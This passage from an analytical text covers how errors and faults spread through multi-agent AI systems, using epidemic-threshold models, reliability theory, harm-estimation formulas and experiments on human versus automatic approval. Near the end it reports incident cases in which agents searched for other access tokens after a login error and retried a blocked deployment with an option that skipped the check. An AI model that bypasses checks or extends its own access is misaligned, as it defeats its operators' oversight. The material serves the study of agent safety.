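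The anomaly that Khan calls a "causal cascade" is closest to the retailer's problem: the system retracts one operation but not another that relied on it. Khan's remedy is a program that records which earlier operations' results each operation read, directly or indirectly. When an operation aborts, the program also aborts everything that relied on it. In 1,000 simulated chains at each of three lengths, the anomaly occurred every time without this protection and never with it.

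Khan also tried the program with live language models. A planning agent wrote a plan, a second agent read it and stored a result, and a supervising agent decided whether to retract the plan. Across 600 sessions with three models, the supervisor retracted 120 plans. The program removed the dependent result in all 120 cases, but lost a fifth of the second agent's work. The score was perfect because, by design, the second agent always read the plan through the shared store. If the planner had shared its plan in a conversation outside the store, the program would have had no link to follow.

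Ordinary logs may not contain enough information to find these cases afterwards. Khan's precise test requires a record of which operations the system aborted and which earlier operations each operation relied on. Without those records, an investigator can only search for values that no surviving operation wrote. That search finds the genuine cases but also returns harmless starting values that nobody logged.

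An agent may also read a value without relying on it. Khan took cases where an agent had read from the store before another agent wrote the relevant value, then reran the first agent with the value in place. A reviewing agent reached a different decision in all 43 cases, an engineering agent in 18 of 33, and an editing agent in none of 100. A language model judged the free-text answers, and a person who checked 60 of the judgements agreed with 59. A system that undid everything downstream of a bad read would therefore have discarded the editing agent's work unnecessarily. That waste is acceptable in a database because rerunning a transaction takes little time, but an agent may have spent an hour on the task.

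How often agents run into these anomalies depends heavily on their design. Stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions in which agents revised a shared workspace and in none of 500 sessions built without one. It was also absent from 600 public records of agent runs, but Khan could convert only those 600 of the collection's 1,242 records, and few of the 600 involved agents that read and then rewrote shared data. Its absence there is therefore weak evidence about systems like the retailer's, where shared records are the main link between agents.

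### Effects that escape the commit

In Khan's model, an operation's writes to the shared store all become visible together or not at all, which is called an atomic commit. But an ordinary tool call affects the outside world immediately. If a tool sends an email or makes a payment halfway through an operation that then aborts, the store returns to its earlier state, but the email or payment is not undone. Khan therefore argues that a system has to stop dependent operations before they affect the outside world, rather than repair them later. Some newer systems delay external effects until the commit.

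External effects can also happen in the wrong order. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, has a standard component that runs all the tool calls from one model response at the same time. Khan gave models a task with five steps: create a database, prepare its structure, load data, build a search index, and switch on live traffic. In 18 of 30 runs, GPT-4o mini requested all five steps in the right order in one response, but the effects happened in a different order in all 18. In some, the software sent live traffic to a database that did not yet exist.

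The tools were simulations with artificial delays, so these figures don't measure how often real deployments fail this way. They also depend on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, which requested one step at a time, avoided the problem completely. Running the calls one after another eliminated the problem for every model.

The fault did not show in the transcripts, because LangGraph returned the results in the order of the requests even when the effects had happened in another order. An engineer who used the transcript to work out which steps depended on which would get the sequence wrong, and might then try to undo the steps in the wrong order.

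### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a related conclusion by studying industrial accidents. *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by how tightly they are coupled and how complex their interactions are. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack. Interactions are complex when parts of the system affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident in which several small failures combine, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

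Perrow's leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. This and other readings misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling. Like the retailer's refund agent, they acted on a record that did not match what had physically happened.

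Complexity contributes to such accidents by hiding part of the dependency graph, and tight coupling contributes by shortening the time available to discover it. Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple, and universities as complex but loosely coupled, which is why a university can make a confusing mistake and still have weeks to sort it out.

Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require incompatible kinds of management. Staff need freedom to investigate when a complex system behaves unexpectedly, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for this, so they must follow drilled procedures. Extra safety devices may not resolve the conflict, since each device adds more interactions.

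Researchers on high-reliability organisations replied to Perrow that some organisations combine strict procedure with local judgement, which he had considered impossible to sustain. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land aircraft in quick succession on a crowded deck. Decisions follow formal rank during routine work, but when the pace rises, the people with the most relevant knowledge make them. Several people watch each landing, and even the most junior sailor on deck must stop operations if they see a danger.

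In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the high-reliability view, but he found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's better. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

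Both theories are hard to test. A long safe record cannot refute the prediction that an accident will happen eventually, and the high-reliability researchers chose organisations that already had good records. These organisations also have more slack than "tightly coupled" suggests. A pilot who misses a carrier landing can usually circle and try again, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart so that they have time to correct an error. Some of the safety that the researchers attribute to good organisation may come from looser coupling.

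The high-reliability practices also depend on people who can see a problem developing and have the power to stop it. A sailor on a flight deck can see an obstruction in an aircraft's path and stop the launch. The retailer's clerk sees only successful payments and cannot halt the supplier's agent.

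## When a fault spreads through connected agents and when it dies out

Tight coupling leaves less time to correct a mistake, but the mistake may still die out if the next agent ignores, questions or corrects it. How far an error spreads depends on how readily agents accept one another's claims, how often they drop false ones, and whose output each agent reads. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines these three factors in a model adapted from research on epidemics.

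### The spread threshold

The model follows one false claim through a group of agents that work in rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it doesn't count. For each agent i, sᵢ(t) is the probability that it has adopted the claim in round t. Three quantities determine how this probability changes:

- β, the adoption probability, is the chance that an agent with the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
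- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent with the claim drops it in one round, through self-correction, an outside check or simple forgetting.
- A, the connection matrix, is a table with a 1 in row i, column j if agent i reads agent j's output, and a 0 if it does not.

The rule for each round is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product runs over every agent j that agent i reads. The term before the plus sign covers an agent that already has the claim and keeps it. The rest covers an agent that does not have it yet, and the square brackets give the chance that at least one of its sources passes the claim on. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads two others that both have the claim, that chance is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%. This calculation assumes the two attempts are independent, which is doubtful when an agent that has just resisted a claim reads it again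 in slightly different words.

While few agents have the claim, their attempts rarely overlap, so the rule simplifies to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Repeated multiplication settles into growth by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. A small error therefore grows when this factor is above 1, which means when

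βρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of a matrix A. In a network, it measures how quickly the number of routes grows with their length. In a mesh of five agents, where everyone reads everyone else, a claim can go to any of four agents at each step, so ρ(A) is 4. In a star of five, the central agent can pass a claim to four others, but each of those can only pass it back, so the number of routes grows fourfold every two steps and ρ(A) is 2. In a one-way chain of five, every route ends within four steps, so ρ(A) is 0.

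Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from groups of five agents that interacted for five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each layout. In each trial they gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it in each round, and they then chose the values of β and δ that best reproduced the average count. The spectral radii below follow from the layouts they describe.

| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents reached by the end |
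|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 | 82% |

The last row shows a range because a random draw decided which links ran both ways. The spectral radius is 1 with one two-way link and 1.73 with four.

The recovery rates are all close to zero, but they are little evidence of how often agents correct mistakes, because a codeword has no meaning and an agent has no reason to doubt it. The experiment measured how well text survives being passed between agents, which is probably close to a worst case for the spread of a false claim.

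### A five-agent mesh in numbers

Suppose one agent in the mesh has the claim and the other four do not. After one round, the first agent still has it with probability 0.975, and each of the others has adopted it with probability 0.37. The expected number of agents with the claim is 0.975 + 4 × 0.37 = 2.455, or 49% of the group. Applying the full rule again gives the later rounds.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
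|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of agents with the claim | 20% | 49% | 78% | 92% | 96% | 97% |

Growth slows only because hardly any agents are left to adopt the claim.

Better recovery alone could not bring this mesh below the threshold, because the recovery rate would have to exceed 1.48 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if every agent dropped the claim after each round, the agents would soon pick it up again from one another. They would have to become more sceptical, so that β fell below 0.25 at the very least, or read fewer of the others. In a one-way ring, where each agent reads only one neighbour, ρ(A) is 1 and a recovery rate above 0.37 would be enough.

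An error dies out below the threshold. If β were 0.1 and δ were 0.5 in the same mesh, the growth factor would be 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The expected number of agents with the claim would fall by at least a tenth each round, to 0.35 or less after ten rounds.

Even above the threshold, an error may reach few agents before a task ends. Xie and colleagues also tested a filter that checks the claims in messages between agents. In a mesh built with AutoGen, a framework in which agents share a group chat, the filter's fastest setting cut the estimated β from 0.26 to 0.05 and the share of agents reached from 76% to 17%. The estimated δ was zero with the filter on, so the mesh was still above the threshold, but the error spread slowly and the task ended before it could go further. For short tasks, the size of β may therefore matter more than whether a system is above the threshold. The researchers call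 the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### How an error crosses a chain that never meets the condition

A one-way chain can never meet the condition, because βρ(A) is zero whatever the value of β. This is correct in a limited sense. Nothing flows back up the chain, so an error cannot keep itself going by returning to agents that have dropped it. But it only has to make four handoffs to reach the last of five agents. With β at 0.92 and one attempt at each handoff, it gets there with probability

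0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72

If the agents have one spare round to repeat a failed handoff, the probability rises to about 95%. The calculation leaves out the tiny recovery rate and treats β as the success rate of one handoff. That interpretation of β is less clear because the fitting method started all five agents with the same probability of having the codeword.

Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to records of deliberate attacks on real frameworks, which allows a rough check. For a four-agent pipeline in LangChain, β was 0.985. Over three handoffs, that predicts a corrupted final output in 96% of runs, which matches the observed rate. For MetaGPT, another four-agent pipeline, β was 0.593. The same calculation predicts 21%, but the observed rate was 94%. MetaGPT's later agents read several earlier documents, not just the latest one, so a false claim can reach them by more than one route. If every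 agent read everything before it, the same β would predict 84%. The spectral radius would still be zero, since no agent passes documents back to an earlier one.

The invented retailer has the same kind of network. The returns agent sends its record to the refund, purchasing and email agents, which send nothing back. By the threshold test the error cannot grow, but it still causes a refund, an order and a false notice. The error could grow only if the network had a loop. For example, false notices might lead customers to return sound goods, and the returns agent might treat those returns as evidence that more batches were defective, which could lead to more false notices.

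The threshold therefore shows whether an error can keep spreading. To find out whether an error will reach an agent that can do serious damage, an engineer has to trace the routes to that agent and estimate how often errors get through.

### Six frameworks and one planted error

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues planted one error in small teams of agents built with six popular frameworks and recorded what share of the agents had adopted it by the end.

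| Framework | Arrangement | Agents | Average share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The teams' reviewing and quality-assurance agents did not reliably stop the error. How the agents were connected mainly affected how fast it spread. In the chains it moved one agent at a time, while in the meshes it reached every agent within three steps. Because the researchers planted the error, the results show how far an error spreads once it exists but don't measure how often one arises.

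In the two star-shaped teams, an error that started with the central agent reached every agent, while one that started with an outer agent reached an average of 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. One agent in a team of four is 25%, so in many runs even the starting agent seems not to have passed the error on. In LangGraph, a supervisor decides which worker acts next and may never have called on the one with the error. The low figures may partly reflect workers that never acted, as well as supervisors that stopped an error.

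Delaying a correction also left more work to repair. In one test, agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of output based on the error when a correction came at step 2, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The test did not measure how many of the corrections succeeded.

### When later agents correct the error

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found instead that errors mostly shrank as they moved down a chain. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. Software split every answer into claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for unsupported content, using reference facts and a language model's judgement. The average score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in the two-agent chains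 and from 0.42 to 0.27 in the three-agent chains.

The researchers also matched claims between one answer and the next to see what had become of them.

| What happened at the next agent | Share of claims followed |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected the false claim | 35.2% |
| It kept the false claim | 21.3% |
| It weakened the false claim | 19.4% |
| It deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| It made the false claim worse | 7.3% |
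| It damaged or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| It changed the claim's meaning | 1.6% |

Agents corrected errors about five times as often as they amplified them, and correction became more common at the second handoff. But in the three-agent chains, the separate score for factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents removed or altered true statements along with false ones.

Seeing earlier answers appears to have helped, although by less than the headline figures imply. In the main result, each model seems to have had a fixed place in the chain, because GPT-5.3's overall score of 0.418 is exactly the first agents' average and Llama 3 70B's score of 0.272 is exactly the third agents' average. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect later models that make fewer unsupported claims anyway. But when Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order so that GPT-5.3 came last,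 the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, well below what it scored in first place, which suggests that differences between the models are not the whole explanation.

The two sets of experiments probably gave different results because the agents differed in what they could check. A model that has read a lot about photosynthesis can recognise a false statement about it. In the six-framework tests, the error concerned the project's own data, so the agents could not use general knowledge to check it. The retailer's false record is similar, because the refund agent has never seen the goods. Adding agents to a chain should help most when each one has its own evidence about the claim.

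### Do more agents mean more errors?

Independent checking was also associated with fewer errors in a larger comparison. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, with the same computing budget for each. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them. In the other three, a coordinator, the agents themselves or both checked the work. Teams with checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, while teams without it made 4.6% more on average.

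The same paper also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, compared with 1.0 for a single agent. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents generated, rather than the number of errors. Measured by failed tasks, the paper puts the ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success rates were 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for teams with a coordinator and 37.0% for separate agents. Separate agents therefore failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, while teams with a coordinator failed almost exactly as often. The separate agents never exchanged messages, so the 17.2 cannot describe errors passing from one agent to another.

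A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the 17.2 figure from Kim and colleagues. Suppose n agents each handle a separate part of a job, each fails independently with probability p, and one wrong part spoils the result. The job then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. With four agents and a 5% failure rate for each, the job fails 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times as often as one agent. If a coordinator catches a fraction d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d)p. The paper quotes the 17.2 alongside this theorem, but Kim and colleagues used at most four agents in their main experiments, so a ratio of failure rates could not have exceeded 4 under the theorem's assumptions.

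The type of task had a larger effect than any of this. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in the game Minecraft, because each step depended on the one before.

### Beliefs recover but irreversible effects do not

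All these experiments tracked only what agents wrote, not payments, deletions or other actions. This matters because agents can act on a false claim before it disappears from the system. The following extension of the model is an inference from its definitions that no experiment has tested.

Let xᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has caused an irreversible effect because of the false claim by round t, and let γ be the chance that an agent with the claim causes one in a given round. Then:

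xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + (1 − xᵢ(t)) × γsᵢ(t)

This equation has no recovery term because an irreversible effect stays in place. The recovery rate δ is zero for effects, even when it is high for beliefs, so the probability xᵢ can never fall.

In the mesh where the error died out, the growth factor was 0.9, so the expected number of agents with the false claim was at most 1 in the starting round, 0.9 in the next, 0.81 in the one after, and so on, for a total of at most 10 agent-rounds of false belief. If each agent with the claim had a 5% chance per round of making a wrong and irreversible payment, the group would make up to 0.5 such payments on average before the claim vanished, and someone who examined the agents' beliefs afterwards would find nothing wrong.

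Sometimes one agent's effect leads directly to another's, as when an order causes the supplier's agent to book a lorry. If δ is zero, the condition for growth becomes βρ(A) > 0, which any network with a loop meets if β is above zero.

Such effects do not necessarily spread everywhere. An agent may be much less likely to act on a claim than to repeat it, since it may look for more evidence before making a payment, or the payment tool may refuse the request. An automation that fires whenever a field changes may act with a probability close to 1, because it does not depend on any belief. The codeword and claim experiments did not measure either probability. The model also assumes that every link gets a new chance to pass on the effect in every round, but many real links get only one.

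### What changes when each link has one chance

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse this one-chance case in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their model, a compromised agent never recovers, and it has one chance to pass the fault along each of its links, with probability q of success. If links are placed at random and agents have c on average, each compromised agent passes the fault to about R = cq others.

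In a large population, the outcome changes sharply at R = 1. Below that value, an outbreak stays limited to a handful of agents. Above it, the outbreak can reach a fraction S of the whole population, where S is the positive solution of

S = 1 − e^(−RS)

When R is 2, S is about 0.80. S is both the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches and the chance that a fault in a randomly chosen agent starts one. The formula closely matched simulations with 4,000 agents, but it describes large populations and would be unreliable for a team of five.

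The two thresholds are closely related. If every agent in the earlier model passed a claim on for exactly one round and then dropped it, δ would be 1 and the condition would become βρ(A) > 1. Nagaraj and Lee's model has no recovery, but its threshold has the same form because each link allows only one attempt to pass the fault on. A fault with permanent effects can therefore die out if agents rarely act on it and get few chances to do so.

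The better model depends on how a system handles old information. An automation that runs once when a batch becomes defective has one chance to do harm, while an agent that rereads the false record every hour has a new chance each time. If the agent acts on the record in 5% of readings, there is a 71% chance that it will act within a day. Limiting an agent to one attempt per change in a record would help contain the error even if the agent's judgement did not improve.

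### Dividing the network

When R is above 1, splitting the agents into groups with no links between them limits how far a single fault can spread. Nagaraj and Lee simulated this with R at 2.

| Isolated groups of equal size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all agents in the worst outbreak | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The outbreak still reaches 80% of the agents inside the affected group. Engineers can also lower R itself, for example by using different models so that a fault in one is less likely to affect another.

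The limit applies only to a fault that starts in one place. If a fault starts in every group at once, because each group is attacked or they all install the same bad update, dividing the agents gives no protection and the total returns to 80%. Most businesses also could not accept complete isolation. The retailer's purchasing agent exists to contact the supplier, so a boundary between them would have to let orders through.

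A division can fail for another reason, which is that agents talk to each other. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared tools and login details, from conversational ones, through which a compromised agent can persuade another to act. The second agent then uses its own legitimate permissions, as in the confused-deputy problem. If the average agent can address c′ others and each accepts a harmful request with probability p, the two routes add up:

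R = cq + c′p

The technical network looks safe on its own when cq is 0.8, but a c′p of 0.4 raises the total to 1.2, and a large outbreak then reaches 31% of the agents. If c′p is 0.8, the total is 1.6 and a large outbreak reaches 64%. When c′p exceeds 1, dividing only the technical network cannot prevent a large outbreak, however many groups there are, because conversations cross every boundary between groups.

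The sum applies if an agent talked into a harmful act can then spread the fault by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, the threshold depends on the larger of cq and c′p, and the example with 0.8 and 0.4 stays below 1. Nagaraj and Lee think the sum is usually the better guide where agents share a workspace, because the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read. That seems right for the retailer, where the harmful act is the false record. However, all the values in their work are illustrative, and nobody has measured c′ or p in a deployed system.

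### Failing together without a cascade

Many agents can also fail at once without passing a fault to one another. If they all run on the same model and that model misreads a certain kind of document, every agent that receives one will make the same mistake. This is called common-cause failure, and dividing the network does not prevent it.

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the cost by simulating customer-service agents that sometimes lose money. They calculate the financial buffer each agent needs to cover its losses at the 99% level, as a bank might for its loans.

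| Agents | Buffer per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents that share a model | $782 |

Independent agents rarely have large losses on the same day, so a shared pool can cover the few that do, and the buffer needed per agent falls towards the average loss of $59. When agents share a model, many of their large losses coincide, so the whole group needs roughly $200,000, about five times the $39,000 that independent agents need. Pooling still helps somewhat, because the shared-model group needs less per agent than one agent would alone.

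These dollar amounts depend on assumed values, including a 3% chance of trouble and a correlation of 0.55 between agents, and are not estimates for any real company. They cover only recoverable losses, because Nagaraj and Lee argue that irreversible losses should be prevented.

A simpler calculation shows why adding agents stops reducing the worst losses. Suppose each agent loses 0.15 units on average from its own unrelated mistakes, and a shared fault that adds 1 unit to every agent's loss occurs 3% of the time. The mean loss per agent is then 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. In a very large group, the unrelated mistakes average out to about 0.15 units per agent, so the worst 5% of outcomes include every case of the shared fault. The fault is present in three-fifths of those outcomes, which makes their average loss 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75 per agent. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Adding more agents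 would not reduce this loss, because the fault would affect them too.

Investigators can easily confuse this pattern with a cascade, since both produce many failures close together. Nagaraj and Lee note that total losses alone cannot distinguish the two. Records of what each agent read, and when, can help, because in a cascade each later failure depends on the output of an earlier one. If the retailer's agents in two warehouses misjudged the same scratch without reading each other's records, the errors had a common cause. A single incident can also involve both, as when a shared flaw produces ten false records and each then sets off its own refunds.

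Using different models may not stop agents from failing together if they follow one another's lead. Nagaraj and Lee analyze a case in which agents share no model, prompt or tool, and their individual mistakes are unrelated, but they rely more on their peers when conditions are bad. This makes their losses rise together, so the average loss is 0.17 overall but 0.29 in the worst 5% of outcomes. Splitting the agents into 16 groups that face separate conditions removes most of the difference, although a disturbance across a whole market would still affect every group.

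The evidence for such deference is mixed. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test first used on finance professionals. The models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. When told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some cases where this was profitable, but they also made more herding trades that were unprofitable. The experiment did not test the assumption that matters here, which is that agents defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee suggest testing this by repeating the experiment with tighter deadlines or conflicting information.

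## How autonomy, reach and recoverability combine

The damage an error does depends on how likely an agent is to make it, how far it reaches and how much of it somebody can repair. Nagaraj and Lee combine these in a formula adapted from the way banks estimate loan losses. A bank multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would fail to recover and by the amount outstanding. The version for an agent is:

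expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Autonomy affects the first factor. Here, autonomy means the number of consequential steps an agent takes between human checks. A payment is a consequential step, but looking up an order usually is not. This measure is simpler than named scales such as Safin and Balta's five levels.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many actions an agent takes per instruction. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The average was about eight when the user made most of the detailed decisions and 16 when the agent did most of the planning. These counts include harmless steps such as reading a file, so the number of consequential steps is lower.

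### How harm grows with the number of steps

Suppose each of T steps has the same chance h of being harmful, independently of the others. The earlier formula for a job split between several agents then gives the probability of at least one harmful action:

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h at 0.004, or 0.4%, this gives:

| Steps between checks | 1 | 12 | 24 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one harmful action | 0.4% | 4.7% | 9.2% | 33.0% |

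Going from 12 steps to 24 slightly less than doubles the probability. Each extra step adds a little less than the last, because it changes the result only if all the earlier steps were harmless. Nagaraj and Lee's formula therefore doesn't support their claim that the probability grows "super-linearly" when h is small. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) applies the same formula to irreversible losses and concludes, more cautiously, that a low error rate per action still adds up to a substantial risk over many actions.

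But harm can grow faster than the number of steps, because later steps may build on an error. Suppose that once one step goes wrong, every step after it is wrong too. Step t is then wrong with probability 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. Adding up these probabilities gives an average of 0.31 wrong steps in a run of 12 and 1.16 in a run of 24, so doubling the steps between checks nearly quadruples the average number of wrong steps.

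More systems may also use the incorrect information before the next check, as in the returns example. A longer gap between checks can therefore increase reach as well as the chance of an error.

Errors seem to start early in runs that fail. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

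### Severity and reach

Severity is the harm that remains after any repair:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

ψ = P(detected in time) × P(repaired, if detected)

Recoverability is written ψ (psi). Suppose a false record at the invented retailer triggers €20 refunds to 500 customers. The retailer has an 80% chance of noticing in time and, if it does, a 75% chance of stopping or recovering the money. Recoverability is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the expected loss per customer is the remaining 40% of €20, or €8. If the returns agent takes 12 steps between checks, each with a 0.4% chance of creating such a record, the chance of at least one is about 4.7%. The expected harm is then about 4.7% × €8 × 500 = €188. Magnitude has to be the harm per customer, because using the total would count the 500 customers twice.

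Better detection achieves little if repair is unlikely. In 31% of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's earlier state would not have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

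For a fully irreversible effect, the chance of repair is zero. Recoverability is then zero too, however quickly somebody detects the error.

An agent's reach can be larger than its usual activity suggests. Nagaraj and Lee include in reach the permissions that an agent has but rarely uses, because an attack may activate them. They compare these permissions to a bank's undrawn credit lines, which borrowers tend to use when they are in trouble.

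### Why the factors get worse together

Multiplying the average of each factor gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. An attack can change them together by making harmful actions more likely, hiding the evidence and giving the agent wider access. Banks call a similar pattern "wrong-way risk", where what a borrower owes tends to rise as the borrower becomes less able to pay.

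Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 agent runs of 12 steps, with a 3% chance of an attack in each. The table shows their main settings and the formula's result for each condition, with magnitude held constant.

| | Normal run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of harm over 12 steps | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| Share of the harm not recovered (1 − ψ) | 15% | 75% |
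| Relative reach | 1 | 2.5 |
| Expected harm per unit of magnitude | 0.007 | 1.70 |

By this calculation, an attacked run causes about 240 times as much expected harm as a normal one. In the full simulation, which also gave irreversible transfers their own probabilities, multiplying the averages produced an expected loss of $838 per run. The true average was $1,775, or 2.12 times as much. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of runs. All the settings are illustrative, so a company could not use 2.12 as a correction factor for its own agents.

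Even without an attacker, an agent that works around obstacles can extend its own reach and disable a safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from its internal incident log. In one, an agent met a login error and began searching for other access tokens. In another, a check blocked a software deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

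### The race between detection and commitment

The chance of detecting an error in time depends on how quickly its effects commit. Suppose a harmful effect commits at a constant rate λ, and somebody detects the error at a constant rate μ. A constant rate means that the chance of the event in the next minute is the same however long it has already taken. If the two are independent, the chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(λ+μ)t). Multiplying this by the commit rate and adding up over all times gives the chance that the harm commits first:

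∫₀^∞ λe^(−(λ+μ)t) dt = λ / (λ + μ)

If harm takes C minutes to commit on average and detection takes D minutes, this equals D / (C + D).

In the returns example, the first irreversible effect is the email sent to customers 30 minutes after the false record. The middle column below treats 30 minutes as the average delay, and the last column treats it as a fixed delay. With a fixed delay, the chance of missing the deadline is e^(−30/D).

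| Average time to detect the error | Harm first, if 30 minutes is an average | Harm first, if 30 minutes is exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (automatic check) | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 30 minutes (attentive clerk) | 50% | 37% |
| 4 hours (busy clerk) | 89% | 88% |
| 24 hours (daily review) | 98% | 98% |

The busy clerk catches only about 11% of errors in time. Even if repair then succeeded 90% of the time, recoverability would be about 0.10.

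A fast check helps only if it detects the error. An automatic check that takes one minute but detects only half of all false records would stop about 48% of them in time. It would still do better than the busy clerk, but detecting even half might be difficult without inspecting the goods.

Review times in software development suggest that a human delay of hours is realistic. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' attempts to fix slow software, found that accepted changes closed after a median of 1.2 hours and rejected ones after 24.3 hours. The longer time is more relevant to this race, because a reviewer has to reject a bad change to stop it. It overstates human delay somewhat, since one of the agents automatically closed some of its own proposals after a week of inactivity. These proposed changes wait for a decision, so a slow review delays the work without letting the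 error through, whereas the retailer's emails go out whether or not the clerk has looked at them.

### Do people catch bad actions when they have to approve them?

If a person must approve each action but catches only a share c of harmful ones, the chance of harm per step falls from h to h(1 − c). Approval therefore may not solve the problem or limit autonomy to a single step, even though no action can commit until the person agrees.

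Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 13.6% refused the command, while an automatic reviewer blocked it in 89% of cases. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

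Putting these figures into the earlier example of 12 steps shows how little such approval would help:

| Who approves each step | Harmful actions caught | Chance of harm over 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 4.7% |
| A person after 50 or more requests | 5% | 4.5% |
| An average tester | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| The automatic reviewer | 89% | 0.5% |

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the experiment may understate how careful people are. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made automatic review the default. In its earlier article, the automatic reviewer did worse, missing 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Still, the gap in the experiment is large. People stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from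 89.0% to 89.6%.

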